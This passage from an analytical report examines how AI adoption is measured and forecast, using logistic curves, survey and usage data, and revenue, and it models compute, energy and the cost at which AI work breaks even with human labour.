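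| Basis | Growth rate per year | Years from 10% to 90% of the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Fit to McKinsey's company surveys, 2017–2025 | 0.25 | 18 |
| Fit to AI's share of job advertisements on Indeed, 2019–2026 | 0.13 | 34 |
| Value chosen for the San Francisco Bay Area | 0.85 | 5 |

The McKinsey fit estimates three numbers from nine yearly readings. Its R-squared, the share of the variation that the curve accounts for, is 0.70, well below that of Griliches's curves for hybrid corn. The surveys cover all kinds of AI, including older machine learning and analytics, so they probably mix several waves of adoption. Gupta and Kumar treat the result as a lower bound for the growth of agents, which seems reasonable, but it does not help estimate where adoption will level off.

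The fit to job advertisements uses 373 weekly readings, but they all come from the same short stretch of the curve, so having so many helps less than one might expect. The fit puts the midpoint in 2030. If that is right, every reading comes from before the midpoint, where estimates of the midpoint are least reliable. The fit's R-squared is only 0.39.

It also does not fit the most recent data. AI's share of job advertisements rose from 2.7% in March 2025 to 4.8% in February 2026, an increase of 78% in eleven months. But a logistic curve with a growth rate of 0.13 cannot grow by more than about 14% in a year. And job advertisements measure demand for people with AI skills, which could rise or fall independently of how many firms use AI.

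The model uses neither fit. Gupta and Kumar set the Bay Area's growth rate at 0.85, its midpoint in early 2024 and its ceiling at 92%, based partly on judgements about patents, investment and the kinds of work done there. They then tested other growth rates with the same midpoint and ceiling. The projected share of occupations at moderate risk or above in 2027 was 2.5% with a rate of 0.40 and 87.3% with a rate of 1.20. These data can support little more than the order of the regions, which stayed the same in the tests.

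Alpay and Alpay (2025), in *Reliability, Embeddedness, and Agency*, tested whether adoption has a logistic shape at all. They followed weekly use of a document-analysis tool among 1,200 office workers at one unnamed Fortune 500 company, with 40 observations over 78 weeks. Use started high, dipped and then rose. Their model adds a novelty effect that fades to a usefulness effect that grows:

A(t) = N e^(−αt) + U (1 − e^(−βt))

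N is the initial use driven by novelty, and α is the speed at which it fades. U is the eventual use driven by usefulness, and β is the speed at which it grows. The typical error was 0.41 for this two-part model and 1.76 for a plain logistic. A logistic can only rise, so it was bound to fit a series with a dip badly, and the two-part model also has one more adjustable number.

The company also changed the tool twice during the study, from a separate chatbot to a feature of existing software and then to an agent, so the later rise may reflect better products. The published estimates don't match the paper's reported low point in week 18. In the paper's own formula, they give a low point in week 5, with use down by less than 1%. At most, the study suggests that counts of active users can fall for a while without having reached a ceiling, and it cannot show what happens across an economy.

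### What helps

Data from after the midpoint help most in estimating the ceiling. *An Analytics Framework for Modeling Residential Photovoltaic Adoption and Decision Dynamics* (Callau-Boix, Toral and Colet, 2026) fitted a logistic curve to home solar installations in Catalonia from June 2016 to May 2024. The fit gave a ceiling of 118,600, give or take 1,200, and a midpoint in January 2023. By the end of the data there were 102,858 home systems, already close to the estimated ceiling.

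At the start of 2022, the same fitted curve was at about 20,000 installations, or 17% of its ceiling, and growth still looked exponential. The narrow margin of error also depends on assuming that the number of potential buyers is constant. A new subsidy or a jump in electricity prices might bring in households that the curve leaves out.

Before a technology reaches its midpoint, a forecaster can estimate the ceiling from other evidence, as Griliches could with crop yields and farm sizes, and use the adoption data only to estimate the growth rate and the midpoint. Suppose adoption was 1.4% last year and is 3.6% now. The midpoint is 2.3 years away if the ceiling is 40%, and 3.1 years away if it is 80%. Doubling the ceiling moves the midpoint by less than a year because adoption is growing so fast. A rough outside estimate of the ceiling can therefore still give a useful date for the midpoint,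 where the curve is steepest, although the eventual level remains as uncertain as before.

Places or industries that adopted earlier can provide some evidence of where the curve will level off. *The Limits to Learning a Diffusion Model* describes a COVID-19 forecasting method that used data from regions where the epidemic had started sooner. Similarly, an AI forecaster could see where adoption levels off among software companies before forecasting it for construction companies. But the ceilings for hybrid corn adoption varied widely between regions, so an early industry may be a poor guide to where adoption will level off in a later one.

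The ceiling may also rise over time. *Toward a new AI winter?* (Roman and Bertolotti, 2026) proposes a theoretical model in which each technology's ceiling rises as related technologies grow. If AI behaves like this, an outside estimate of the ceiling based on today's products will be too low.

A fitted ceiling can also be corrected for its usual bias. Wagenvoort simulates many curves with the growth rate and noise found in the real data, measures how far their fitted ceilings fall short on average, and scales up the real estimate to match. In simulations that stopped at 5% of the true ceiling, this brought the median estimate close to the true value, and the middle half of estimates fell between 0.6 and 1.25 times that value. The method requires assuming the right kind of curve and noise, and it works less well when data are few and noisy. Wagenvoort could not determine how valid it was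 for the electric car data, which had 15 yearly readings, and the McKinsey series has only nine.

A range shows the uncertainty better than a single curve, whatever the forecasting method. A forecaster can try many ceilings, find the best-fitting growth rate and midpoint for each, discard the combinations that still fit badly and report the rest. Even careful forecasts can have very wide ranges. Wagenvoort built a forecasting model from 120 historical technologies and applied it to solar power, which has decades of data. The median forecast for 2050 was about 80,000 terawatt-hours a year, with a 90% range from 13,000 to 470,000.

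The range of forecasts is usually narrow for the near future and widens quickly. Someone who had only the first three years of the two curves at the start of this section, and considered only those two ceilings, could forecast adoption of 8 to 10% in year 4 and 29 to 78% in year 8.

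## What surveys, usage counts and revenue show about AI adoption

Early adoption figures can show whether AI use is still rising and how quickly, but not where it will level off. Estimates of current use depend heavily on the survey. In the United States in late 2025, 18% of firms used AI, 41% of workers used generative AI (models that produce text, images or code) in their jobs, and 78% of the labour force worked for a firm that used some kind of AI. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note, compares the three surveys behind these figures.

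### People

The 41% comes from the Real-Time Population Survey (RPS), which a group of American economists has run online since 2020. It has included questions about generative AI every quarter since August 2024. About 5,000 Americans aged 18 to 64 answer each time. They belong to a commercial panel of volunteers, so the economists weight the answers to match the whole population. Workers say whether they use generative AI for their job and whether they use it outside work. Anyone who says yes to either counts as a user, however rarely they use it.

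The table's overall series comes from Bick, Blandin and Deming's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall*, and its job series comes from their *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*.

| Quarter | Any use (% of adults 18–64) | Use for work (% of employed adults) |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | 44.6 | 33.3 |
| Q4 2024 | 46.3 | 31.0 |
| Q1 2025 | 48.0 | 32.7 |
| Q2 2025 | 51.9 | 35.1 |
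| Q3 2025 | 54.5 | 37.4 |
| Q4 2025 | 55.9 | 40.7 |
| Q1 2026 | 57.9 | 43.4 |
| Q2 2026 | 61.8 | 45.2 |

Overall use rose by 9.9 percentage points between the third quarters of 2024 and 2025, and by the same amount between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026. This growth is nearly linear, as it is in the middle of an S-curve.

Use for work, by contrast, grew faster over time, gaining 4 points in the year to the third quarter of 2025 and 10 points in the year to the second quarter of 2026. The last three quarterly gains were 3.4, 2.7 and 1.8 points, so growth might be starting to slow. But each wave includes only about 3,500 workers, and chance alone could easily produce a decline of that size in the gains.

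Older versions of the survey's results don't match the figures in this table. *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2024, revised in early 2025) put overall use in late 2024 at nearly 40%, while the current series has 46% for the same quarter. A chart that joined the two would show a false increase.

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?*, a regularly updated monitor, puts AI adoption at 62% in May 2026. This matches the RPS figure but should not count as separate confirmation, because the RPS is one of the surveys the lab tracks. The monitor also shows that nearly 90% of users use AI every week, but only about a quarter use it every day. Two of its three surveys of AI use at work showed use still rising, while the third, by Hartley and colleagues, showed a fall.

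Microsoft estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 worldwide who used a generative AI product during a given period. It bases the estimate on telemetry, the usage records that software sends back to its maker, and adjusts for internet access, population and the devices missing from those records. Microsoft's *Global AI adoption in 2025* reported a rise from 15.1% in the first half of 2025 to 16.3% in the second half, and *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026) reported a further rise to 17.8% in the first quarter of 2026.

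The midpoints of the first two periods are six months apart, and those of the last two are only four and a half months apart. At a yearly rate, growth rose from 2.4 points to 4, a larger acceleration than in the raw numbers. The last period is also shorter, which gives occasional users less time to appear in the count, so its figure may be slightly low. The evidence is still weak, because there are only three adjusted readings and they come from Microsoft, which sells AI products.

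By Microsoft's measure, 31.3% of working-age Americans used AI in early 2026, about half the RPS figure. Mixing the two sources causes confusion. For example, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) says generative AI reached 53% adoption within three years and, in the same paragraph, ranks the United States 24th in the world at 28.3%. The 28.3% figure matches Microsoft's estimate for late 2025.

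Microsoft's country figures are more useful for judging the ceiling. In the United Arab Emirates, the leading country, adoption rose from 59.4% to 64.0% and then 70.1% over the same three periods. Adoption there has therefore not begun to level off at 70%, although the ceiling may be lower in other countries, as with hybrid corn.

User counts suggest a slowdown in late 2025, but only for one product, ChatGPT. Its weekly users grew from under 400 million in January to nearly 800 million in August, or roughly 50 million a month, according to Epoch AI's *The changing drivers of LLM adoption* (2025). Between August and November, its monthly users rose about 5%, while those of Google's Gemini rose about 30%. OpenAI's more recent reports describe growth by region, with the fastest in Africa and Asia, but do not give a total.

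Epoch AI's polling also shows how much the wording of a question affects the answers. In November 2025, 38.9% of American registered voters told its polling partner that they used AI tools at least once or twice a week, barely more than in the summer. When asked instead whether they had used any AI tool in the past week, about 57% said yes. Someone who reads an AI-written answer above their search results might well say yes only to the second question.

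### Firms

The US Census Bureau asks firms about AI every two weeks in its Business Trends and Outlook Survey. The 1.2 million businesses in the sample answer in rotation, and around 20,000 replied in each round at the end of 2025. For two years the Bureau asked whether the business had used AI in the last two weeks "in producing goods or services". In November 2025 it changed the wording to "in any of its business functions". A builder who had a chatbot write the firm's advertisements could reasonably have answered no to the old question but would answer yes to the new one.

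Under the old question, adoption rose by 3.9 percentage points, or 68%, in the year to September 2025, to just below 10%. Under the new question, it was about 18% by December. Most of that apparent doubling in three months came from the change in wording. The change raised the figure by 159% among manufacturers and by 47% in professional services such as law and consulting, where AI is more likely to help produce what the firm sells. An S-curve fitted to the combined series would be steepest in the weeks when the questionnaire changed.

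Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, used a longer set of questions that the Bureau added between November 2025 and January 2026. They also found 18% of firms using AI, or 32% when they weighted each firm by its number of employees. Firms expected the 18% to reach 22% within six months. Such expectations have some value as forecasts, since Allen found that those firms held at the start of 2025 were about right by June. If the share did rise by 4 points in six months, it would be growing faster than before in percentage points but more slowly relative to its size, as expected on the lower half of an S-curve.

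Weighting firms by employment can change the measured adoption rate substantially because most firms are tiny and most people work for large ones. In a group of 100 firms, 95 might have 10 employees each and five might have 500 each. If 14 of the small firms and four of the large ones use AI, the adoption rate is 18% when every firm counts equally and 62% when firms are weighted by employment.

The 78% figure comes from the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta's Survey of Business Uncertainty, which covers senior executives and weights firms by employment. Allen thinks that differences in samples and units are probably the main reason it is so much higher than the Census figure. This is doubtful, because weighting the Census figure by employment raises it only from 18% to 32%, which closes less than a quarter of the gap. Allen suggests several other causes that could explain the rest, such as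 Census respondents thinking that only substantial use counts, and executives feeling pressure to report that their firms use AI.

A similar gap appears among large firms alone. In a McKinsey survey of mostly large firms, 88% had used AI in at least one business function, compared with about 30% of firms with more than 250 employees in the Census survey (Federal Reserve, 2026).

These disagreements affect where firms seem to be on the curve. At 18% adoption, most of the growth could still be ahead, while at 78% or 88% little growth is left except from existing users doing more. Executives surveyed in seven countries between May and July 2026 seem to hold the second view. Stanford Digital Economy Lab reports that, on net, only 4% of firms expected to start using AI in the next three years.

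Polls of employees show faster change. In Gallup's polls, the share who said their organisation had adopted AI rose three points to 41% in the first quarter of 2026 and six points to 47% in the second, according to Semafor's *More US employees are using AI, poll finds* (2026). Employees may not know what their employer uses, but this is the most recent of these readings.

### Intensity, and the test of Flight's claim

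The daily-use figures that Flight called "unexpectedly stable" in the February essay, Citadel Securities' *2026 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026), come from the RPS.

In November 2025, 12% of American workers had used generative AI every day of the previous week, according to the RPS figures that Allen reproduces. That share had risen by 2.9 points, or about a third, in a year. The number of workers who used it at all had also grown by about a third, so daily users made up 29% of users at both dates. The phrase "unexpectedly stable" fits that 29% share, but not the growing number of daily users.

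Gallup's polls allow a test with later data. Gallup asks employees how often they use AI in their role, from daily to never, and recent waves have had more than 20,000 respondents. Tech.co's *Poll* reports the 2023 figure for daily use. Kemp's *AI Use at Work Rises* and *Frequent Use of AI in the Workplace Continued to Rise in Q4* cover 2025. The 2026 figures come from Gallup (2026), Semafor and Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence*.

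| Gallup wave | Employees using AI daily (%) |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 4 |
| Q2 2025 | 8 |
| Q3 2025 | 10 |
| Q4 2025 | 12 |
| Q1 2026 | 13 |
| Q2 2026 | 15 |
| Q3 2026 | 16 |

Daily use rose by about 2 points a year between 2023 and mid-2025, and by more than 6 points a year after that. The acceleration began months before Flight wrote. Since then, daily use has risen by one or two points a quarter, without a second acceleration.

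Part of the rise in daily use came from people who already used AI. In the last quarter of 2025, daily use rose while the total number of users stayed flat. Between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, the share of employees who used AI at all rose from 40% to 52%, and the share of those users who used it daily rose from a fifth to nearly three tenths. Gallup's figures contradict Flight's claim about stability.

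Flight's conclusion about jobs could still hold, because people can use a tool every day without anyone losing a job to it. Bonney and colleagues found that 66% of firms using AI did so to help people with their tasks and that only 2% had cut staff because of it. Kemp (2026), in *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*, found that frequent users spent less time searching and writing, while most reported no change in collaboration or mental effort.

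Counting work hours measures the intensity of AI use more closely than counting daily users. According to The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* (2026), which also uses the RPS, the share of workers who had used AI for work in the past week rose from 28.2% in the third quarter of 2024 to 39.2% in the second quarter of 2026. AI assisted with 4.1% of all work hours at about the start of that period and 6.3% at the end. Weekly users therefore increased by 39% and assisted hours by 54%, so hours per weekly user grew by only about a tenth in nearly two years, and most of the increase in assisted hours came from new users. Workers also reported saving 2.2% of all work hours, up from 1.6%.

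Most firms and workers still use AI for a narrow range of work. In the Census data, 57% of firms that use AI use it in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) showed workers the ten most important tasks in their occupation and asked which ones they used AI for. They call the result "widespread but shallow" because in four out of five occupations more than 20% of workers used AI, but no single task had an adoption rate above 70%.

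Company data show people's use of AI deepening faster. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) followed a sample of personal-plan accounts opened since October 2025. Six months after signing up, people sent 50% more messages a day than at the start and had tried twice as many kinds of task. In *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that its figures understate use at work because they leave out business plans and the coding agent Codex.

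Token use has grown even faster. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October 2024 that the company's token volume had grown fiftyfold in under a year. ChatGPT's users had at most tripled, so Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* estimated that tokens per user might have grown up to twentyfold. Longer answers and other companies' programs that run on OpenAI's models explain some of this increase. But the contrast with the survey is large. Someone who spends two minutes giving an agent an hour's work may use more tokens than in a whole day of chatting.

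### Revenue

Revenue reflects both the number of customers and how much each one buys. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) rose from $13 billion in August 2025 to $19 billion in mid-December. That is roughly threefold growth a year, compared with 4.3-fold before then. Epoch AI considered this close enough to the earlier trend, because annualised figures are noisy.

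The rise of 46% came while ChatGPT's user growth was slowing. Revenue can climb while user numbers flatten partly because most users pay nothing. ChatGPT had 35 million personal subscribers in July 2025, less than a tenth of its users. When someone moves from the free version to the $200-a-month plan, OpenAI gains $2,400 a year and no new user. Its revenue also grows without new users when an employer buys a plan for staff who already used free accounts. Many employers could still do this in late 2025, when 36% of Epoch AI's weekly AI users had used it for work but only 18% said that their job gave them access to a chatbot.

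Companies that pay by the token, such as the heaviest spenders in the Ramp payment records, can raise their spending almost without limit.

Revenue is an imperfect measure of AI adoption. It is concentrated among a few large buyers, so it can grow quickly while the median firm changes little. It can also understate growth in use when prices fall. If a company spends 10% more on tokens that have become 40% cheaper, it gets 83% more of them. Revenue also leaves out free users, who make up most of ChatGPT's audience.

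### Personal computers and the internet at the same age

Bick, Blandin and Deming also compared the spread of generative AI with that of personal computers and the internet, counting from the release of each technology's first mass-market product. Use of generative AI at work had spread as fast as the personal computer did, and overall use had spread faster than that of either older technology.

Epoch AI examined how quickly technologies have spread among American households since 1900. Electricity took about four decades to reach 70% of households and the telephone about six, but later technologies spread faster. If that trend had continued, a technology introduced in 2022, the year ChatGPT appeared, would take about 12 years to reach half of the population. In the RPS, overall use of generative AI passed 50% in two and a half years. The trend excludes technologies that never reached 70%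 of households, and it counts households while the RPS counts people. Neither problem seems large enough to explain a gap of more than nine years.

A bigger difference is that adopting a personal computer meant buying an expensive machine and finding a place for it, while adopting a chatbot meant opening a web page on a device people already owned, usually at no cost. The price of chatbots therefore started below what nearly everyone was willing to pay, so a fast start is unsurprising under the threshold model of diffusion. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected to the comparison for this reason and because it ignores how many hours people spend using each technology.

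The result for workplaces looks less impressive because a free tool that needs no installation had spread only as fast as a machine that employers had to buy. Price cannot have been the main obstacle for office workers who already had a computer.

The comparison also leaves out a difference in supply. Every new computer user needed a new computer, so factory output limited adoption. AI users share machines in data centres, and someone who asks one question a week adds almost nothing to the load. AI can therefore gain hundreds of millions of light users with relatively few chips, but supply becomes a problem when those users start to use it more.

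### Slow organisations and fast agents

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI will spread through the economy over decades, much as electricity did. They distinguish three steps: inventing better AI methods, companies building products with them, and people and organisations changing how they work to take advantage, which is slower. The last step depends on training, reorganisation, law and trust, which better models do little to speed up. They expect caution to slow it further where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine.

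Bonney and colleagues' finding that firms use AI narrowly fits this argument. So does a comparison in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), an Equitable Growth column by the RPS researchers. A common measure based on job tasks predicts that 61% of medical secretaries and administrative assistants would use AI. Only 16.8% do. AI can help with much of their work, but they handle private records, and errors can have serious consequences.

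One reply is that slow organisations may not survive. *Recursive technology, non-recursive adoption, and Schumpeterian displacement* (2026), an Offsetting Behaviour blog post about Flight's essay, alludes in its title to the economist Joseph Schumpeter, who described how new firms with better methods drive out old ones. A new firm can organise itself around AI from the start and has no existing operations to protect. Allen cites research showing a jump in the formation of AI-related businesses in 2023, and other work in which younger firms are active users. This evidence is suggestive, but it does not show these firms taking customers from slower rivals on a large scale.

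The other reply is that agents depend less on habit than chatbots do. People have to remember to use a chatbot, think of a question and do something with the answer. An agent with a standing instruction requires none of this after the first day. It can also come inside a product that people already use, like van Geelen's spellchecker. Epoch AI found that nearly all paid use of Anthropic's models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, moved to the newest one within two months of its release. If the newest model can do an hour's work alone and the previous one could do only ten minutes' worth, existing customers get that ability without any growth in adoption.

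Software development is the clearest case so far. Microsoft reports that pushes, which programmers use to upload and share code changes, rose 78% worldwide in the year to early 2026, and credits better AI coding tools. Other occupations may not follow as quickly, because programmers can run an agent's code to see whether it works and many choose their own tools. Outside programming, use is also rising among managers, who decide whether to reorganise a department around agents. Bick and colleagues found that the share of American managers who use generative AI for work rose from 49.6% to 71.9% in the year to the second quarter of 2026, more than twice the gain among all workers.

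Few organisations used AI agents in 2025. Stanford HAI reports that the share was in single-digit percentages in nearly every business function. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor, but it describes the products of 2025, and adoption is also low in the first year of any S-curve.

The best evidence on how quickly habits change comes from the RPS. Workers with at least six months' experience of generative AI use it for more of their tasks than less experienced workers who do similar work, and people whose jobs make them likely to use it at work are also more likely to use it at home. Bick and colleagues think the first use is harder to learn than later ones. If they are right, the large group who began in 2025 and 2026 will keep increasing their use for some time after the number of users stops growing.

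## How much computing each use of AI needs, and when it costs more than labour

Four factors link the adoption of AI to its use of electricity:

electricity = users × tasks per user × tokens per task × energy per token

The electricity used for AI inference is, by definition, the number of users multiplied by tasks per user, tokens per task and energy per token, where energy per token includes a share of the data centre's cooling. Because the factors multiply, modest changes compound. If users rise by 20%, tasks per user by 50% and tokens per task fourfold, while energy per token falls by three quarters, electricity use rises by 80%.

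The first two factors have grown fairly slowly in the American surveys, but AI providers report faster growth. The International Energy Agency (IEA) reported in April 2026 that the number of active users of the main model providers had tripled in a year.

Tokens per task vary far more. A chat reply in 2023 took a few hundred tokens, while an agent's job now takes around 96,000, according to the investor newsletter *Token Economics*. The figure for agents is rough because their jobs range from a few minutes of work to many hours.

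Companies disclose little about energy per token, so the most useful figures are for whole tasks, which combine the last two factors. The IEA found that the energy needed for a given task had recently fallen at least tenfold a year. If AI answered all the world's conventional internet searches with simple text replies, those replies would use less than 4 TWh a year, under 1% of what data centres use. But agents and video generation can use hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a text query.

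A small share of energy-intensive tasks can therefore cancel a year of efficiency gains. If an agent's task takes 1,000 times the energy of a text query, and 1% of tasks move from chatbots to agents, the average energy per task rises about 11-fold.

Something like this seems to be happening, judging by the IEA's numbers. Electricity use in AI-focused data centres rose 50% in 2025. With three times the users and a tenth of the energy per task, it should have fallen by 70%, so each user must have generated about five times as much work, through more tasks or heavier ones. This calculation is crude because those data centres also train models and the tenfold fall may not apply to every system. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) cites an experimental study in which energy efficiency improved only 3.1-fold between 2023 and 2025, excluding gains from better chips. If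 energy per task fell only fourfold in the year, work per user would have doubled.

### Long contexts and Flight's square law

Flight claimed in April that compute demand grows with the square of task complexity, because an agent's context keeps growing. A task ten times as complex would then need a hundred times the compute.

Attention, the part of a language model that compares each token with the tokens before it, needs compute that grows roughly with the square of the text's length. A text of 1,000 tokens has about 500,000 pairs of tokens to compare, and one of 2,000 tokens has about 2 million. The rest of the model does the same amount of work on every token, so its compute grows in proportion to length.

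In a hypothetical model, comparing a token with 50,000 earlier ones, which is the work of attention, takes as much compute as all the other work on that token. Attention then makes up 5% of the compute for a text of 5,000 tokens, a third at 50,000 tokens and five sixths at 500,000. Going from 5,000 to 50,000 tokens multiplies the total compute by 14, and going from 50,000 to 500,000 multiplies it by 40. If compute grew with the square of the text's length, each of these steps would multiply it by 100.

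In practice, the computer stores the intermediate results for earlier tokens in a key-value cache and does new work only on the new token. Flight described the model as running through its full context again for each new token, which would be true without caching.

Caching saves a lot of computation for agents, which call the model many times. Suppose an agent makes 50 calls and adds 2,000 tokens to its context each time. Without a cache that lasts from one call to the next, the model would process 2,000 tokens on the first call, 4,000 on the second and so on, for a total of 2.55 million. With the cache, it would process only the 2,000 new tokens on each call, for a total of 100,000.

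Even with caching, attention must compare each new token with all the stored ones, and the cache takes up chip memory in proportion to the length of the context. Compressed caches reduce the memory needed, and sparse attention reduces the number of comparisons by comparing each token with only some of the earlier ones. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) lists both among a steady stream of savings.

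Even where the square law holds, it applies to the length of the context, which is a poor measure of a task's complexity. Checking a thousand invoices for missing dates is simple but takes a lot of text, while a hard mathematical proof may fit on a page. An agent can also divide its work into shorter contexts. In the invented model, ten contexts of 50,000 tokens take a quarter of the compute of one context of 500,000. Better models may also need fewer tokens for the same problem. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million tokens in April 2025 to score about 27% on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, and that GPT-5.2 used about 5 million in December to reach the same score.

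Flight provided no measurements of how compute changes with complexity. The April paper gives good reason to expect agents to use far more compute than chatbots, but not to expect compute to grow with the square of complexity.

### The cost limit as a formula

Flight's February essay for Citadel Securities argued that firms would stop replacing people wherever compute cost more than labour. Compute is only part of the cost of using AI, because someone has to check the work and some of it will be wrong. AI is cheaper than a person on a task when

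(C + V) / p < H × w

C is the compute cost of one attempt, V is the cost of checking it, and p is the share of attempts that succeed. H is the number of hours a person would take, and w is the hourly cost of their time. Dividing by p gives the cost per success, because a task that succeeds 70% of the time takes 1.43 attempts on average.

Suppose a task takes a person two hours at $50 an hour, or $100. An AI agent uses five million tokens per attempt at $5 per million, which costs $25, and someone spends 15 minutes checking the result, which costs $12.50. If 70% of attempts succeed, each successful task costs $37.50 / 0.7, or about $54. AI would cost more than the person if tokens rose above $11.50 per million, 2.3 times the original price.

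The limit on the token price is the same if the firm gives the task to a person after one failed attempt. The average cost is then $37.50 plus 30% of $100, or $67.50, rather than $54, but it still reaches $100 when tokens cost $11.50 per million.

The other inputs matter as much as the token price. Each row below changes one of them:

| Change to the example | Cost with AI | Token price at which AI's advantage ends (per million) |
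|---|---|---|
| None | $54 | $11.50 |
| 40% of attempts succeed | $94 | $5.50 |
| Checking takes an hour | $107 | $4.00 |
| The agent uses 20 million tokens | $161 | $2.88 |

If tokens were free, the original task would still cost about $18, all of it for checking. The formula assumes that the checker catches every failure, but a missed error can cost far more than the task itself.

A fair cost comparison has to count failed attempts by people as well as by AI. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated what human researchers spend on the NanoGPT speedrun, a project to cut the time needed to train a small language model. Each 1% improvement took roughly 16 hours, or about $2,500 at $150 an hour, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. Most of that time went into ideas that did not work, so counting only the successful hours would have made human labour look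 much cheaper than it is. METR stressed that the estimate was very uncertain.

### Why long tasks cost more

The success rate usually falls as tasks get longer, and this gives Flight's conclusion a stronger basis than the square law does. *Agent economics*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, builds on a model by the philosopher Toby Ord in which an agent's chance of success halves with each extra stretch of work. If that stretch, the half-life, is h hours of human work, then

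p = 2^(−H/h)

An agent with a half-life of two hours succeeds on half of two-hour tasks, a quarter of four-hour tasks and 6% of eight-hour tasks. Its cost per success therefore rises exponentially with task length, while the cost of a person's labour rises in proportion to it.

Leave out checking, and let c be the cost of the compute that replaces one hour of human work. The two costs are equal when

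H = h × log₂(w/c)

With a half-life of two hours, a wage of $50 an hour and compute at $5 an hour, AI is cheaper on tasks of up to 6.6 hours. Cutting the price of compute tenfold raises that limit to 13.3 hours, as does doubling the half-life. *Agent economics* concludes that price cuts alone cannot raise the limit much, and that reliability matters most.

The calculation assumes that the agent must do the whole job before anyone checks it. For an eight-hour job with the same numbers and $12.50 for each check, one attempt costs $52.50 and succeeds 6% of the time, so each success costs $840 on average, compared with $400 for a person. Splitting the job into four two-hour stages, with a check after each, reduces the average cost to $180. Some work is hard to split this way, but software, accounts and research reports often have natural stages.

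Reliability has also improved quickly. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord notes that the length of task agents complete half the time, the half-life in this model, has grown exponentially for seven years. He worries that the published trend leaves out what those runs cost. If each new AI model can complete longer tasks only at a much higher cost per hour of work, the boundary will move more slowly than the trend suggests.

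### Overspent budgets

Uber became the best-known example of a company surprised by its AI bill. Its chief technology officer said in April that the company had already spent its AI budget for the year. Flight calculated that Uber was spending at about 3.5 times the planned pace, if the budget covered the calendar year. Ramp's *The tokenmaxxing comedown* (2026) says the money lasted four months, which would mean three times the planned pace. Uber's president, Andrew Macdonald, said it was hard to connect the rising spending with more value for customers.

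Other companies cut back too. By June, Amazon had removed a leaderboard that ranked employees by token use and Microsoft had cancelled subscriptions to the coding agent Claude Code, according to Citadel Securities (2026).

A company can overspend its AI budget without the AI costing more than labour. The average firm in Ramp's records increased its monthly spending on tokens thirteenfold in the year to January 2026, so a budget set in 2025 could easily be too small. Macdonald's doubt about what the spending produced is more relevant. Leaderboards that reward token use also encourage people to run tasks that no one would have paid a person to do.

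SemiAnalysis, a research firm that models AI revenue, expected the heaviest users, who supply most of the revenue, to cut their spending only a little. Spending did fall briefly in August, when the top 1% of firms in Ramp's records cut theirs by 9.7% per employee (Ramp, *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*, 2026), although August is a holiday month and the figure is volatile. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that by October these firms were spending a median of $10,200 per employee per month, or $122,400 a year, which is as much as another salary in many jobs. The median firm spent $16.32 a month.

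### Token prices and task prices

The median listed price of AI tokens fell from about $30 per million in early 2023 to under $0.50 in early 2026, according to *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026). Ramp's data show that the price American businesses actually paid fell from $1.15 in March 2026 to $0.68 in early September, partly because of price cuts and partly because businesses moved to cheaper models. OpenAI cut the price of its GPT-5.6 Luna model by 80%, and Roytburg (2026), in *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom*, describes companies steering employees away from the most expensive models.

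Neither measure holds quality constant. One way to do so is to measure the least anyone must spend to reach a given test score, which METR (2026) calls expenditure at a fixed score. This measure is undefined for tasks that no model can do yet.

Gundlach and colleagues estimated this kind of price from April 2024 to November 2025, using tests of science, mathematics and software engineering. The cost of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. They attribute a factor of about 3 to better algorithms, 1.3 to better hardware, and much of the rest to competition between providers. The cost fell much faster for high scores than for low ones. On the science test, it fell 31-fold a year in the highest score band and 1.7-fold in the lowest.

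These estimates are uncertain. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives a 90% range of 1.5 to 6.8 for algorithms' contribution on the science test. An older Epoch AI estimate put the yearly price fall at 9-fold to 900-fold, but it compared prices per token. Newer models often use more tokens to answer a question, so Gundlach and colleagues' method of pricing the whole test suits the break-even formula better.

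The price of the best available performance, however, has risen. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the newest leading models on these tests rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because the models were larger and reasoned for longer.

The two trends have opposite effects on the earlier example. If the price of compute for that task falls fivefold in a year, to $5, the cost of a success drops from $54 to $25. If the firm always uses the newest model and its costs follow the other trend, compute costs between $75 and $450, and the task costs between $87.50 and $462.50 even with no failures. Routine tasks should therefore move further below the cost limit each year, while tasks that only the newest models can do may start above it.

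Epoch AI expects the second group to join the first fairly soon. In its example, an agent that can first do a valuable job for $50,000 could do it for $500 two years later if costs fall tenfold a year. It cautions that small models that learn by imitating larger ones tend to be more brittle and to do better on tests than in ordinary use, so the real fall in price may be smaller than the measured one.

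### Chip prices and the demand for tokens

Flight's cost limit stops automation only if a shortage raises the price of compute faster than efficiency gains reduce the amount each task needs. In the earlier example, better algorithms alone would cut the compute cost from $25 to about $8 in a year. The price of using a chip would have to rise almost sevenfold in that year to reach the limit.

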